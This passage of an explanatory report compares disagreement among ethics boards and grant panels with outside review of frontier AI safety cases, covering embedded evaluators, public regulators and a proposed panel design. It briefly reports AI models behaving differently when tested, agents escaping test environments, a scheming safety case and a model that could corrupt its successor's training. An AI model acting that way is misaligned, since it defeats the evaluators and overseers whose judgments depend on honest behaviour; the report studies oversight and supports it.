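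Ethics boards can face commercial pressure too, since some are businesses, including the one that approved the Government Accountability Office's fake device. But the pressure on AI auditors may be stronger, because there are only a few leading AI companies and an auditor that loses one as a client may struggle to replace it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Without such safeguards, commercial pressure would tend to push every panel towards approval, so it would cause errors that panels share as well as individual ones.

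A model may behave differently when someone tests it, a problem with no close parallel in ethics review, where a research protocol stays the same whoever reads it. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the same reassuring results will mislead every panel that relies on them. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases may increasingly need evidence from a model's internal workings or its training. Bloomfield and Littlewood would call this forced diversity, which means deliberately choosing a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

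Other differences make it harder to draw conclusions about AI panels from ethics boards. AI panels will see few cases because there are few developers, so they will have little precedent to draw on. That could make them less consistent, although precedents can also make boards differ from one another. With few cases, they can also spend more time on each. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case spent about four person-months on it, while English ethics committees typically allow 45 minutes for a study. The extra work could plausibly make an AI panel more accurate than an ethics board, though nobody has tested this. But a panel that judged ten systems a year, one of them unsafe, would need decades to learn its own error rate.

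An accurate audit finding about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change the model and the software around it, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two panels that review a system a month apart could therefore disagree and both be right, so their disagreement would be weaker evidence of error than disagreement between ethics boards reviewing the same unchanged protocol.

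But the changes can also make a system unsafe after a panel has correctly approved it. If 5% of the safe systems that the single panel approved became unsafe after later updates, the unsafe share of its approvals would rise from 3% to about 8%. Having more panels review the original version would not prevent this. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

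## Does central review make judgments more reliable?

Central review gives every site in a study the same decision, usually sooner, but nobody has shown that the decision is more likely to be right. It also ends most of the duplicate reviews that revealed how much boards disagree. Something similar has started in AI, where a handful of outside evaluators, chosen by the developers, now review the largest companies.

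### How a single IRB works

When a study uses a single IRB, all participating hospitals agree to rely on one board to review the protocol and consent form. Each hospital tells the board about relevant state laws and local requirements, and stays responsible for how its own staff carry out the study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports a standard agreement called SMART IRB, so that hospitals don't have to negotiate a new one for each study.

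NIH announced its single-IRB policy in 2016 and put it into effect in January 2018. The policy requires NIH-funded studies in which several American sites follow the same protocol to use one review board. The Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded collaborative studies in January 2020. The agency that funds a study chooses the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes.

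Trials of drugs and devices also come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose regulations allow sites to share a board but don't require it. In September 2022 the FDA proposed requiring a single IRB for multi-site trials, with some exceptions. Nearly four years later, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up clinical research, still described the FDA as "considering rulemaking", and the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of the plan lists only "a potential rulemaking". The FDA had apparently issued no final rule by early December 2026. Until it does, each site of a trial without federal money can still hold its own review.

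England has gone further by having one committee's opinion cover every National Health Service site in a study, whoever funds the study. Each hospital then decides only whether it has the staff and facilities to take part.

### Time, cost and quality

The National Cancer Institute set up a central board in 2001 for its large cancer trials. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of staff at sites that used the central board and at sites that relied on their own. Reviews took about 34 fewer days at the sites that used the central board, and research staff spent about six fewer hours on each. Sites chose whether to join, so some of the difference may be because those that joined had better organised research offices.

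But the central board cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. Each initial review cost about $717 less, and the savings covered roughly $106,000 of the board's $161,000 monthly running cost. If savings rise with use and running costs stay fixed, the board would have needed about 50% more use to break even. Wagner and colleagues thought the savings would have been larger if institutions had used the board as intended.

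The researchers did not compare the quality of the reviews, because quality has no standard definition. So the study doesn't show whether the central board caught more or fewer problems than local boards.

HHS argues more confidently that having dozens of sites review the same document adds to the burden "without any corresponding benefit to research participants", but it gives no measurement to support this. A second board can help participants if the researchers apply its corrections at the other sites. Something like this probably happened in the German and Austrian studies described earlier, where the later boards asked for fewer changes than the first.

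The department may also overestimate the time that a single IRB would save. It says that ethics approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols anyone, but it doesn't give a separate figure for each. Elsewhere it names budgets and contracts as key barriers. Some boards also wait for the FDA to clear a drug for testing before they look at the protocol. Duplicate review doesn't cause that delay, which also affects trials at a single hospital.

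### Does one opinion settle the disagreement?

Edwards, Stone and Swift, who reviewed the evidence on ethics committees, object that a single opinion may hide disagreement without resolving it, since the other committees are not asked for their views.

In England, a trial gets a single opinion, but any of 64 boards may give it, and three of the twelve that reviewed the WHEAT feeding trial refused it. Suppose ten hospitals want to join a similar trial, and any board has a one in four chance of refusing. If each hospital asks its own board, two or three will usually be refused, and all ten will take part only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If one board decides for everyone, all ten will take part 75% of the time and none will the other 25%. On average, a quarter of the hospitals are refused either way. Central review removes the differences between hospitals, but the decision still depends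 on which board gets the application.

When one board decides for every hospital, its mistakes can endanger participants at all of them. One of the sixteen boards in the ventilation trial waived informed consent. If the hospitals had picked one of those boards at random to decide for them all, there would have been a one in sixteen chance that every patient lost that protection.

Local boards worry that a distant board won't know the hospital or its patients. Klitzman's example of the hospital that accepted only private-pay patients supports this concern. A central board can ask for local facts, but it has to know what to ask, and a form about state law and consent wording would probably not have revealed that policy.

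Despite these objections, a central board would at least have given all the ventilation trial's patients the same protections, and it can build up expertise. The National Cancer Institute runs separate central boards for adult and childhood cancers, so their members see far more cancer trials than a typical hospital board does. Their past decisions also form one body of precedent instead of dozens. This should make each board more consistent with itself, and its members may spot dangers that a general board would miss. But nobody seems to have measured either benefit, and among the Norwegian grant reviewers described earlier, subject experts disagreed more than average.

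### Who chooses and pays the board?

Commercial boards charge for their reviews, and the company running a trial usually chooses which one to hire. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that independent boards, which are mostly commercial, handled 48% of reviews of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Their share will probably grow if the FDA makes single review compulsory, because they are already set up to cover many sites.

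A board that depends on fees has a reason to be quick and agreeable. The clearest warning is still GAO's undercover test in 2009, in which Coast approved a fake device study that two other boards had rejected. GAO's investigators also registered a fictitious board with HHS, and a real research company contacted it about approving the company's part in a trial involving invasive surgery. A sponsor looking for a lenient board could therefore find one, and federal registration was no evidence that a board was competent or even real.

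In 2002, the FDA proposed requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews. The department's inspector general had reported that some researchers were taking rejected studies to a second board without telling it about the first. The FDA dropped the idea in 2006 because it concluded that shopping for boards was not enough of a problem to justify a rule. That is weak reassurance, since shopping is hard to detect when nobody has to report it. Disclosure would also take little effort, and in the model in the previous section, an approval meant far less once two hidden refusals were disclosed.

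A single-IRB rule only partly limits IRB shopping. It stops a sponsor from getting different decisions for different sites, but the sponsor can still choose a lenient board at the start unless someone else assigns it.

GAO's 2023 report recommended that HHS and the FDA, which oversee the boards, assess every year whether they inspect enough of them, and that they bring experts together to work out how to measure a board's effectiveness. So fourteen years after the undercover test, the government still could not judge a central board's quality by its results.

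### Who picks the reviewers of AI?

AI developers have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers, and until recently they also had a lot of control over what those reviewers could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

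The terms improved in the autumn, after several incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and internal tools. Dmytro Sizov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes the main conditions. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

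Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

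OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the actual terms are more restrictive.

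| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
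| Evaluator may explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other restrictions could matter more than the redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

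In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

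Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That doesn't make the work less useful, but it would be a mistake to count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion.

### What can readers check?

Redaction rights matter a great deal because readers can't easily tell whether the evidence removed from a report was reassuring or alarming. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might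 therefore have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot find out.

METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that assessment, which is much broader than the "narrow" categories in the October announcement. The value of the new terms will depend on which version Anthropic applies.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that would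 read it in private. This seems right, and a second group of technical experts could read it on the same terms.

### Is an embedded evaluator independent?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting reviewers inside the company. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. But a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company is using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot test. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

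Apollo Research also argues from accumulated expertise. Developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but detecting scheming takes other skills, which an outside group can build up and apply at several companies. This works only if outside review becomes normal practice rather than a one-off favour from one developer. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its arguments are still good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, claims more modestly that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it.

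In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

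METR does have one kind of independence that commercial ethics boards lack. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. So there is no good reason to think METR is simply doing Anthropic a favour. Friendship can still affect how much benefit of the doubt a reviewer gives, and reviewers who share an office and a professional circle with developers may also share their assumptions.

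The point about authority is harder to answer. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the objection. But Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its resident examiners, so the comparison with them fails on the most important point. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even without a threat or payment.

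Shopping for reviewers also works differently in AI, because evaluators don't approve or refuse a model. A company has no refusal to hide, but it can choose friendlier evaluators, give them a narrow task, or not renew an agreement. Transluce has negotiated a partial remedy, under which it will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This is close to the disclosure rule the FDA abandoned, and every evaluator could ask for the same terms.

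METR now works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, which makes it something like a central board for the industry. It can compare the two companies and apply what it learns at one to the other. But any blind spot METR has will probably affect its work at both.

### Would a public reviewer be better?

A public body can have the authority that METR lacks. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A developer that sells in Europe can't switch to a more lenient evaluator or withdraw the AI Office's access after a bad report.

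*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an opinion post, describes another example, this one American, which it treats as backdoor regulation. According to the post, a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of Anthropic's cybersecurity filters during the negotiations that ended a suspension. Anthropic could previously loosen such filters whenever it liked, but the post argues that it now effectively can't. The episode suggests that a public reviewer can change what a company does very quickly, but it doesn't show whether the agency chose the right thresholds or whether another agency would have chosen the same ones.

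Public reviewers have interests of their own. HHS oversees ethics boards, but the purpose of its 2026 plan is to stop early trials from moving to China and Australia. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race could press its AI reviewers to be lenient, and one that dislikes a particular company could press them to be strict with it. Public bodies also need people who understand the technology as well as the developers do. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

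The government could play a weaker role, registering private reviewers and leaving the judging to them. GAO's findings are a reason for caution about this approach, because HHS took it with ethics boards and registered one that didn't exist.

### Which disagreements can a central reviewer remove?

A central reviewer, public or private, is most useful when people disagree about what a rule means. It can decide what counts as "severe harm" or "minimal risk", so that everyone can apply the same definition. It can also help obtain missing information, if it has the power to demand documents and the expertise to know which ones to ask for.

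Central review does much less to resolve disagreements about values. When a single board rules on opt-out consent, or a single office decides how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, the decision settles what will happen, but most people who disagreed before will still disagree. Settling what will happen may be enough if the body has a legitimate claim to decide for the public. A parliament or a regulator has a much better claim than an evaluator the developer invited.

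Central review is worst at reducing inconsistency caused by chance. The verdict can still depend on which members attend or which doubt someone raises first, and it now applies everywhere. Adding independent reviewers to the central panel would help, and so would occasionally repeating reviews, as NeurIPS and the Health Research Authority have done. An AI regulator could send a few safety cases each year to a second panel and publish how often it disagreed with the first. Without such a check, a central reviewer will look perfectly consistent because there is no other verdict to compare with its own.

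## Do structured criteria and independent scoring make reviewers agree?

Detailed instructions and joint practice can make reviewers agree much more often, but mainly with the people they trained with. Separate groups using the same tool still disagree a lot. Scoring in private before a discussion has a more modest benefit. It shows how far apart the reviewers were to begin with.

### Ten headings for every committee

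The simplest tool is a template. England's Health Research Authority gives its committees ten "review domains", such as a study's design, recruitment, risks and consent process, and its form for taking minutes follows them. All twenty committees in the sleep box exercise used the form, but Trace and Kolstoe found that their comments seldom appeared under the most suitable headings. Sometimes the only entry under a heading was "No issues were raised in this area", but an issue from that area appeared later among the reasons for the decision. Some of the staff who take the minutes apparently dislike the form and would rather record the discussion as it happens.

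The committees' concerns still diverged. Trace and Kolstoe did not compare them with committees that worked without the form, so the form may have helped a little. But its headings only list topics to discuss and don't define what counts as a problem. A committee that accepts opt-out consent and one that thinks it unethical can both fill in the consent section correctly.

Templates should be better at preventing simple omissions. Most boards in the ventilation trial approved consent forms that lacked a required element, and a list of the required elements beside the form would probably have prevented that.

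### From headings to rules

Rating tools go further and turn a reviewer's answers into a grade. Reviewers use RoB 2, published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, to grade the risk that bias has distorted a clinical trial's result. It has 22 questions in five areas, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. Flowcharts convert the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", first for each area and then overall.

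These rules alone did not produce much agreement. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which four people applied the tool to 70 trials and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.16. It also cites a check of 267 published reviews, which found that about 82% had graded whole trials, although the tool is meant for one result at a time. Like the English committees, many reviewers did not use the form as intended.

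*Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more specific instructions would help raters agree. Four raters reviewing cannabis treatments for multiple sclerosis first tried the tool on five trials, and their agreement on the overall grade was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). They then wrote a guide to answering each question for this disease and treatment. The practice round and the guide took about 40 hours. With the guide, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other eleven, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

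This is a large improvement, though 0.42 is still less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the guide and how much from practice.

In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) compared two kinds of training in an earlier version of the tool, randomly assigning two inexperienced physical therapy students to each. One pair heard a one-hour lecture. The other pair heard the same lecture, received explicit decision rules and worked through ten practice papers with an expert, which took about eight hours in all. All four students then graded 56 trials.

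The intensively trained students had kappas of 0.93 to 1.00 with each other, depending on the question, while the other pair had kappas of 0 to 0.38. But the intensively trained pair's joint grades agreed less closely with those of two experienced raters, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.90. The lowest was for whether the people measuring a trial's outcome knew which treatment each patient had received, a question on which the two students had agreed perfectly with each other.

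Each group had only two students, so the exact figures mean little. One of the experts had trained the students, so the comparison probably overstates how well the training worked.

### Why agreement after a meeting is different

In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers separately applied RoB 2 to 20 trials. Their kappa was 0.40, even though both could see draft answers from the same AI model, which may have raised their agreement. One reviewer tended to choose "some concerns" or "high risk" where the other chose "low risk". The two then met, reread the official guidance and agreed on every question.

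That final agreement is almost no evidence of reliability, because the purpose of the meeting was to reach it. If two reviewers each toss a coin and then talk until they agree, their final verdicts will always match. But a second pair using the same method will match the first pair only half the time, so the kappa between the pairs is zero.

Real reviewers do better than coins, but they too agree more within a group than between groups. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014) had pairs of reviewers grade 109 physical therapy trials that Cochrane reviewers had already graded. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.55 within the new panel before the pairs settled their differences, but 0.02 between the panel's settled grades and the Cochrane grades. The Cochrane reviewers had rated 66 trials as high risk, and the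 panel only 31.

Some of that gap may arise because the two groups sometimes judged different outcomes, since 12 of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings covered. But kappa also fell from 0.79 within the panel to 0.30 between the groups on whether researchers could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, and that judgment shouldn't depend on the outcome.

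Research on grant panels helps explain how this happens. In the NIH experiment described earlier, discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that scores converged more when reviewers spent more time on remarks about whether a score was right, such as the chair's comment that 4 was a very good score. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) adds that panel members anchor their own scores to those the assigned reviewers announce.

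In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, two panels started from the same scores and written comments but diverged on all four proposals they both discussed. One panel included community members and the other had only scientists, so their composition may explain the difference.

Discussion can still help. One reviewer may have noticed a flaw that the other missed, and da Costa and colleagues think discussion made the less-trained students' grades more accurate. But it may change fewer outcomes than its length suggests. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line, in either direction.

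### Two assessors score AI software

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) applies structured scoring to the security of AI software. It defines 62 security controls, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or having a plan for incidents. An assessor inspects specified files and scores each control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). A program then calculates how feasible various known attacks would be. Huang and colleagues proved that the program follows its rules consistently. For example, strengthening a control can never make an attack look easier. The proofs don't cover the scores, which people still assign.

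Two assessors separately scored 15 controls on each of two projects. They gave identical scores on 18 of the 30 (60%) and were within one level on 29 (96.7%). Huang and colleagues report three kappas for these results, because on a scale with several levels kappa can penalise large gaps more than small ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalties in this table follow from the published scores.

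| Penalty for each disagreement | Observed average | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever its size | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Number of levels apart | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Number of levels apart, squared | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

Agreement across the same thirty pairs of scores can therefore look mediocre or fairly good, depending on which figure is used. The most lenient figure is appropriate only if one-level differences hardly matter. Huang and colleagues argue that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results, but their own rules give reason to doubt this. If an essential defence scores 0, the program gives the attack its highest feasibility rating, so the difference between 0 and 1 can be decisive. In seven of the twelve disagreements, one of the two scores was 0.

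Many of the disagreements were over whether a written description was enough. For instance, a project's documentation might describe vulnerability scanning without any file showing that scans ran automatically. The vulnerability scanning control produced the only two-level gap, with one assessor giving 0 and the other 2. One assessor gave the higher score five times and the other seven, so neither was stricter across the board. On two controls, they disagreed in the same direction for both projects, which suggests that each consistently interpreted the rules differently from the other. More examples in the instructions might prevent such disagreements.

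When the files were still ambiguous after a second look, the assessors kept the lower score. This rule gives developers a reason to supply proof, though it doesn't show which assessor was right. A similar rule could be useful for AI safety cases. Anthropic had filters against requests for help with weapons, but they were not running on its contractor platforms. An assessor who accepted a description of the filters as proof would have missed this gap.

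### Score the parts, then discuss the whole

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a procedure for judgments like these in their book *Noise*. "Noise" is their word for unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from the book, recommends the procedure for any decision that involves weighing several aspects of a plan. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, had already described it for companies:

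1. The decision-makers choose a handful of separate questions in advance.
2. People score each question on its own evidence, without letting each other's scores or their answers to other questions influence them.
3. The group goes through the scores one question at a time, and nobody argues for an overall verdict until all of them are on display.
4. The group then discusses the whole decision and votes, using its judgment and not a fixed formula.

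The delay is there because people form an overall impression early and interpret later facts to fit it. A reviewer who admires a company's tests might judge its monitoring too leniently. The group should start with any questions that could each be enough to reject the proposal.

The best evidence for the procedure comes from hiring. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's general interview ratings with separate scores for six traits. The average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than the old ratings, and combining it with an intuitive judgment at the end worked best. Dozens of later studies also found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions. This is evidence about correctness and not just agreement, because an employer eventually finds out how a recruit performs.

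There is much less evidence for complex decisions. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted the procedure said it saved time and improved several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues admit that measuring its effects will take years.

*Quantifying Effects of Automated Noise Auditing Notices and Decision Structuring* (Srinivasan, 2022), a Harvard bachelor's thesis, tested an attempt to automate parts of the idea. It asked 300 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some answered questions meant to structure their thinking, and others received notices about how inconsistent people's judgments tend to be. Neither made their predictions more consistent or more accurate. This is weak evidence against the full procedure, since the participants were not experts and did not score parts of a case for a later discussion. The three psychiatrists who rated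 AI responses are a more worrying example, because splitting a judgment into parts can't help much if people interpret the parts differently, and they agreed poorly even with eight separate scales and 90 minutes of joint practice.

The version for company boards also has a weakness, because board members start with ratings proposed by the team behind the report and then decide whether to change them. Grant reviewers anchor strongly on announced scores, so a safety panel would do better to score before seeing anyone else's rating.

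### Reasons, precedents and audits

Written reasons make it easier to see why reviewers disagreed. The English committees' minutes often did not make clear why similar discussions had ended in different opinions. A sentence explaining each score would at least show whether two reviewers had relied on different facts or read a rule differently.

Reviewers can also use their recorded reasons as precedents. D'Souza and colleagues graded 49 results from trials of remote treatment for alcohol and drug use, and wrote down how they had interpreted RoB 2's questions. For example, they assumed that patients who dropped out had probably relapsed. If researchers counted dropouts as relapses, their trial could still get a low-risk grade for missing data, but if they estimated the missing results with a common statistical method, it could only get a high-risk grade.

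Another team could reasonably write the opposite rule and be just as consistent internally, but it would disagree with the first team whenever the rule applied. Panels therefore need to share their precedents. D'Souza and colleagues suggest that RoB 2's website provide a template for recording and sharing such decisions.

Routine duplicate review would show whether these measures are working. The Health Research Authority already sends the results of its shared exercises to the committees and uses them to plan training. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee whose decisions differ widely from the others' might need training or mentoring, but might also have been right. They also think the exercises depend too much on the quality of the minutes.

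An audit takes less work if it uses cases that two teams have already reviewed in the normal course of their work. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* recommends this approach because it shows how people use a tool in practice. Duplicate review can also improve the decisions themselves. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council found in a randomised trial that having two independent panels score fellowship applications made its funding decisions more reliable.

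### A proposed design for an AI panel

A regulator could combine these tools to judge AI safety cases. This is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested the whole combination.

1. Before the developer submits its case, the regulator defines "severe harm", the system and uses that the case must cover, and how long an approval lasts. It also specifies what evidence earns each score from 0 (no support) to 3 (strong support). The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to choose their own definition of severe harm.
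2. Five reviewers each write down ways the system could cause severe harm before they read the developer's list.
3. Each reviewer privately scores every claim, gives a reason and seals the result. A separate question asks whether the reviewer believes the claim, since METR sometimes believed a conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported.
4. A sixth person, who has no vote, writes the strongest case against approval. The job rotates, so that nobody becomes the permanent critic.
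5. The panel opens the scores and starts with the claims that divided it most. Reviewers may change their scores, but the panel keeps both sets and records the cause of any remaining disagreement.
6. The regulator picks one case in five at random and sends it to two panels from the start. Neither panel knows which verdict will count.

Here are sealed scores for an invented case in which each claim needs at least a 2.

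| Claim | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails the dangerous-capability tests | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The results carry over to real use | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring would catch misuse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The developer has missed no serious hazard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The twenty scores average exactly 2, so a panel that went by the overall average would approve the system. But the reviewers' scores for real use run from 0 to 3. Suppose their reasons show that Reviewers 2 and 4 assumed the model would have internet access and the others assumed it wouldn't. The regulator's definitions didn't cover this, so the regulator clarifies them and everyone scores the claim again.

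Reviewer 5 is outvoted four to one on the last claim, but may have noticed something the others missed, such as a platform that the developer's report doesn't mention. If any reviewer gives this claim a 0 and names a specific hazard, the panel should withhold approval until the developer answers with evidence, whatever the other scores are. One stubborn reviewer could then hold up a safe system, so the developer should be able to ask a second panel to rule on the objection.

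If each panel needs about four person-months, as the DeepMind review did, having a second panel review one case in five adds an average of 0.8 person-months per case. The small number of cases is a harder problem. If two panels disagree on two of their first ten shared cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Comparing scores claim by claim would give more data, though claims within one case are not independent. The regulator should publish agreement on the sealed scores as well as on the final verdicts, because only the sealed scores show how reliable individual reviewers are.

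### The hazard that isn't on the list

The main objection to structured review is that a checklist can make reviewers agree while they miss the most important hazard. Huang and colleagues could check only 15 of their 62 controls from public code. Many of the others depend on internal records, such as those of incident drills and supplier checks. Two assessors working from public code could therefore agree on all 15 controls without knowing anything about the rest.

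DeepMind built its scheming case around stealth and situational awareness. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues drew up their own list of routes to severe harm and found some that did not fit that framing. For example, ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming. Staff who relied too much on AI might also let safeguards weaken, which a later model could exploit. Reviewers using a form that covered only stealth and situational awareness might have agreed closely on both without considering these dangers.

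A checklist could also make reviewers less likely to look for hazards that aren't on it. As an invented example, suppose each of five reviewers, working independently and without a checklist, has a 30% chance of noticing an unusual hazard. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. If filling in a checklist takes so much attention that each reviewer's chance falls to 5%, the panel's chance falls to 23%. To reduce this risk, reviewers should write their own lists of hazards before they see the checklist.

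Comparing two panels' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If one panel lists ten hazards and the other lists eight, with four in common, the second panel found 40% of the first panel's hazards. If it also found 40% of all the hazards, there are about twenty in total. The panels found fourteen between them, so both missed about six. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if the panels tend to notice the same hazards, so the regulator should also plant known hazards in practice cases and count how many panels find them.

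## Can AI models serve as consistent reviewers?

AI models can be very consistent reviewers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people. A model usually gives the same answer when asked again, and different models often agree, partly because they make the same mistakes. Consistent models can still disagree with experts, and in the largest comparison below, a model gave much higher marks than the experts did. Models seem most useful for finding omissions and raising doubts that people can check.

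### Asking one model again

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT extract key facts from Japanese research protocols and consent forms, ten times for each task. The newer GPT-4o described the study design and the risks and benefits accurately every time, and the aims and background eight times out of ten. The older GPT-4 got the aims and background fully right only three times. The researchers still rated its reproducibility as "high" because they accepted partly accurate answers and compared each answer with the source document rather than with the other answers.

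GPT-4o was much more consistent with detailed instructions. When they specified which parts of the document to read and how to set out the answer, it listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs. With ordinary instructions it listed between three and eight, including the protection of personal information, which isn't really a benefit of taking part. One person checked all the answers, and nobody compared them with a board's. The task was also much easier than ethics review, since finding a trial's stated benefits doesn't require deciding whether they justify its risks.

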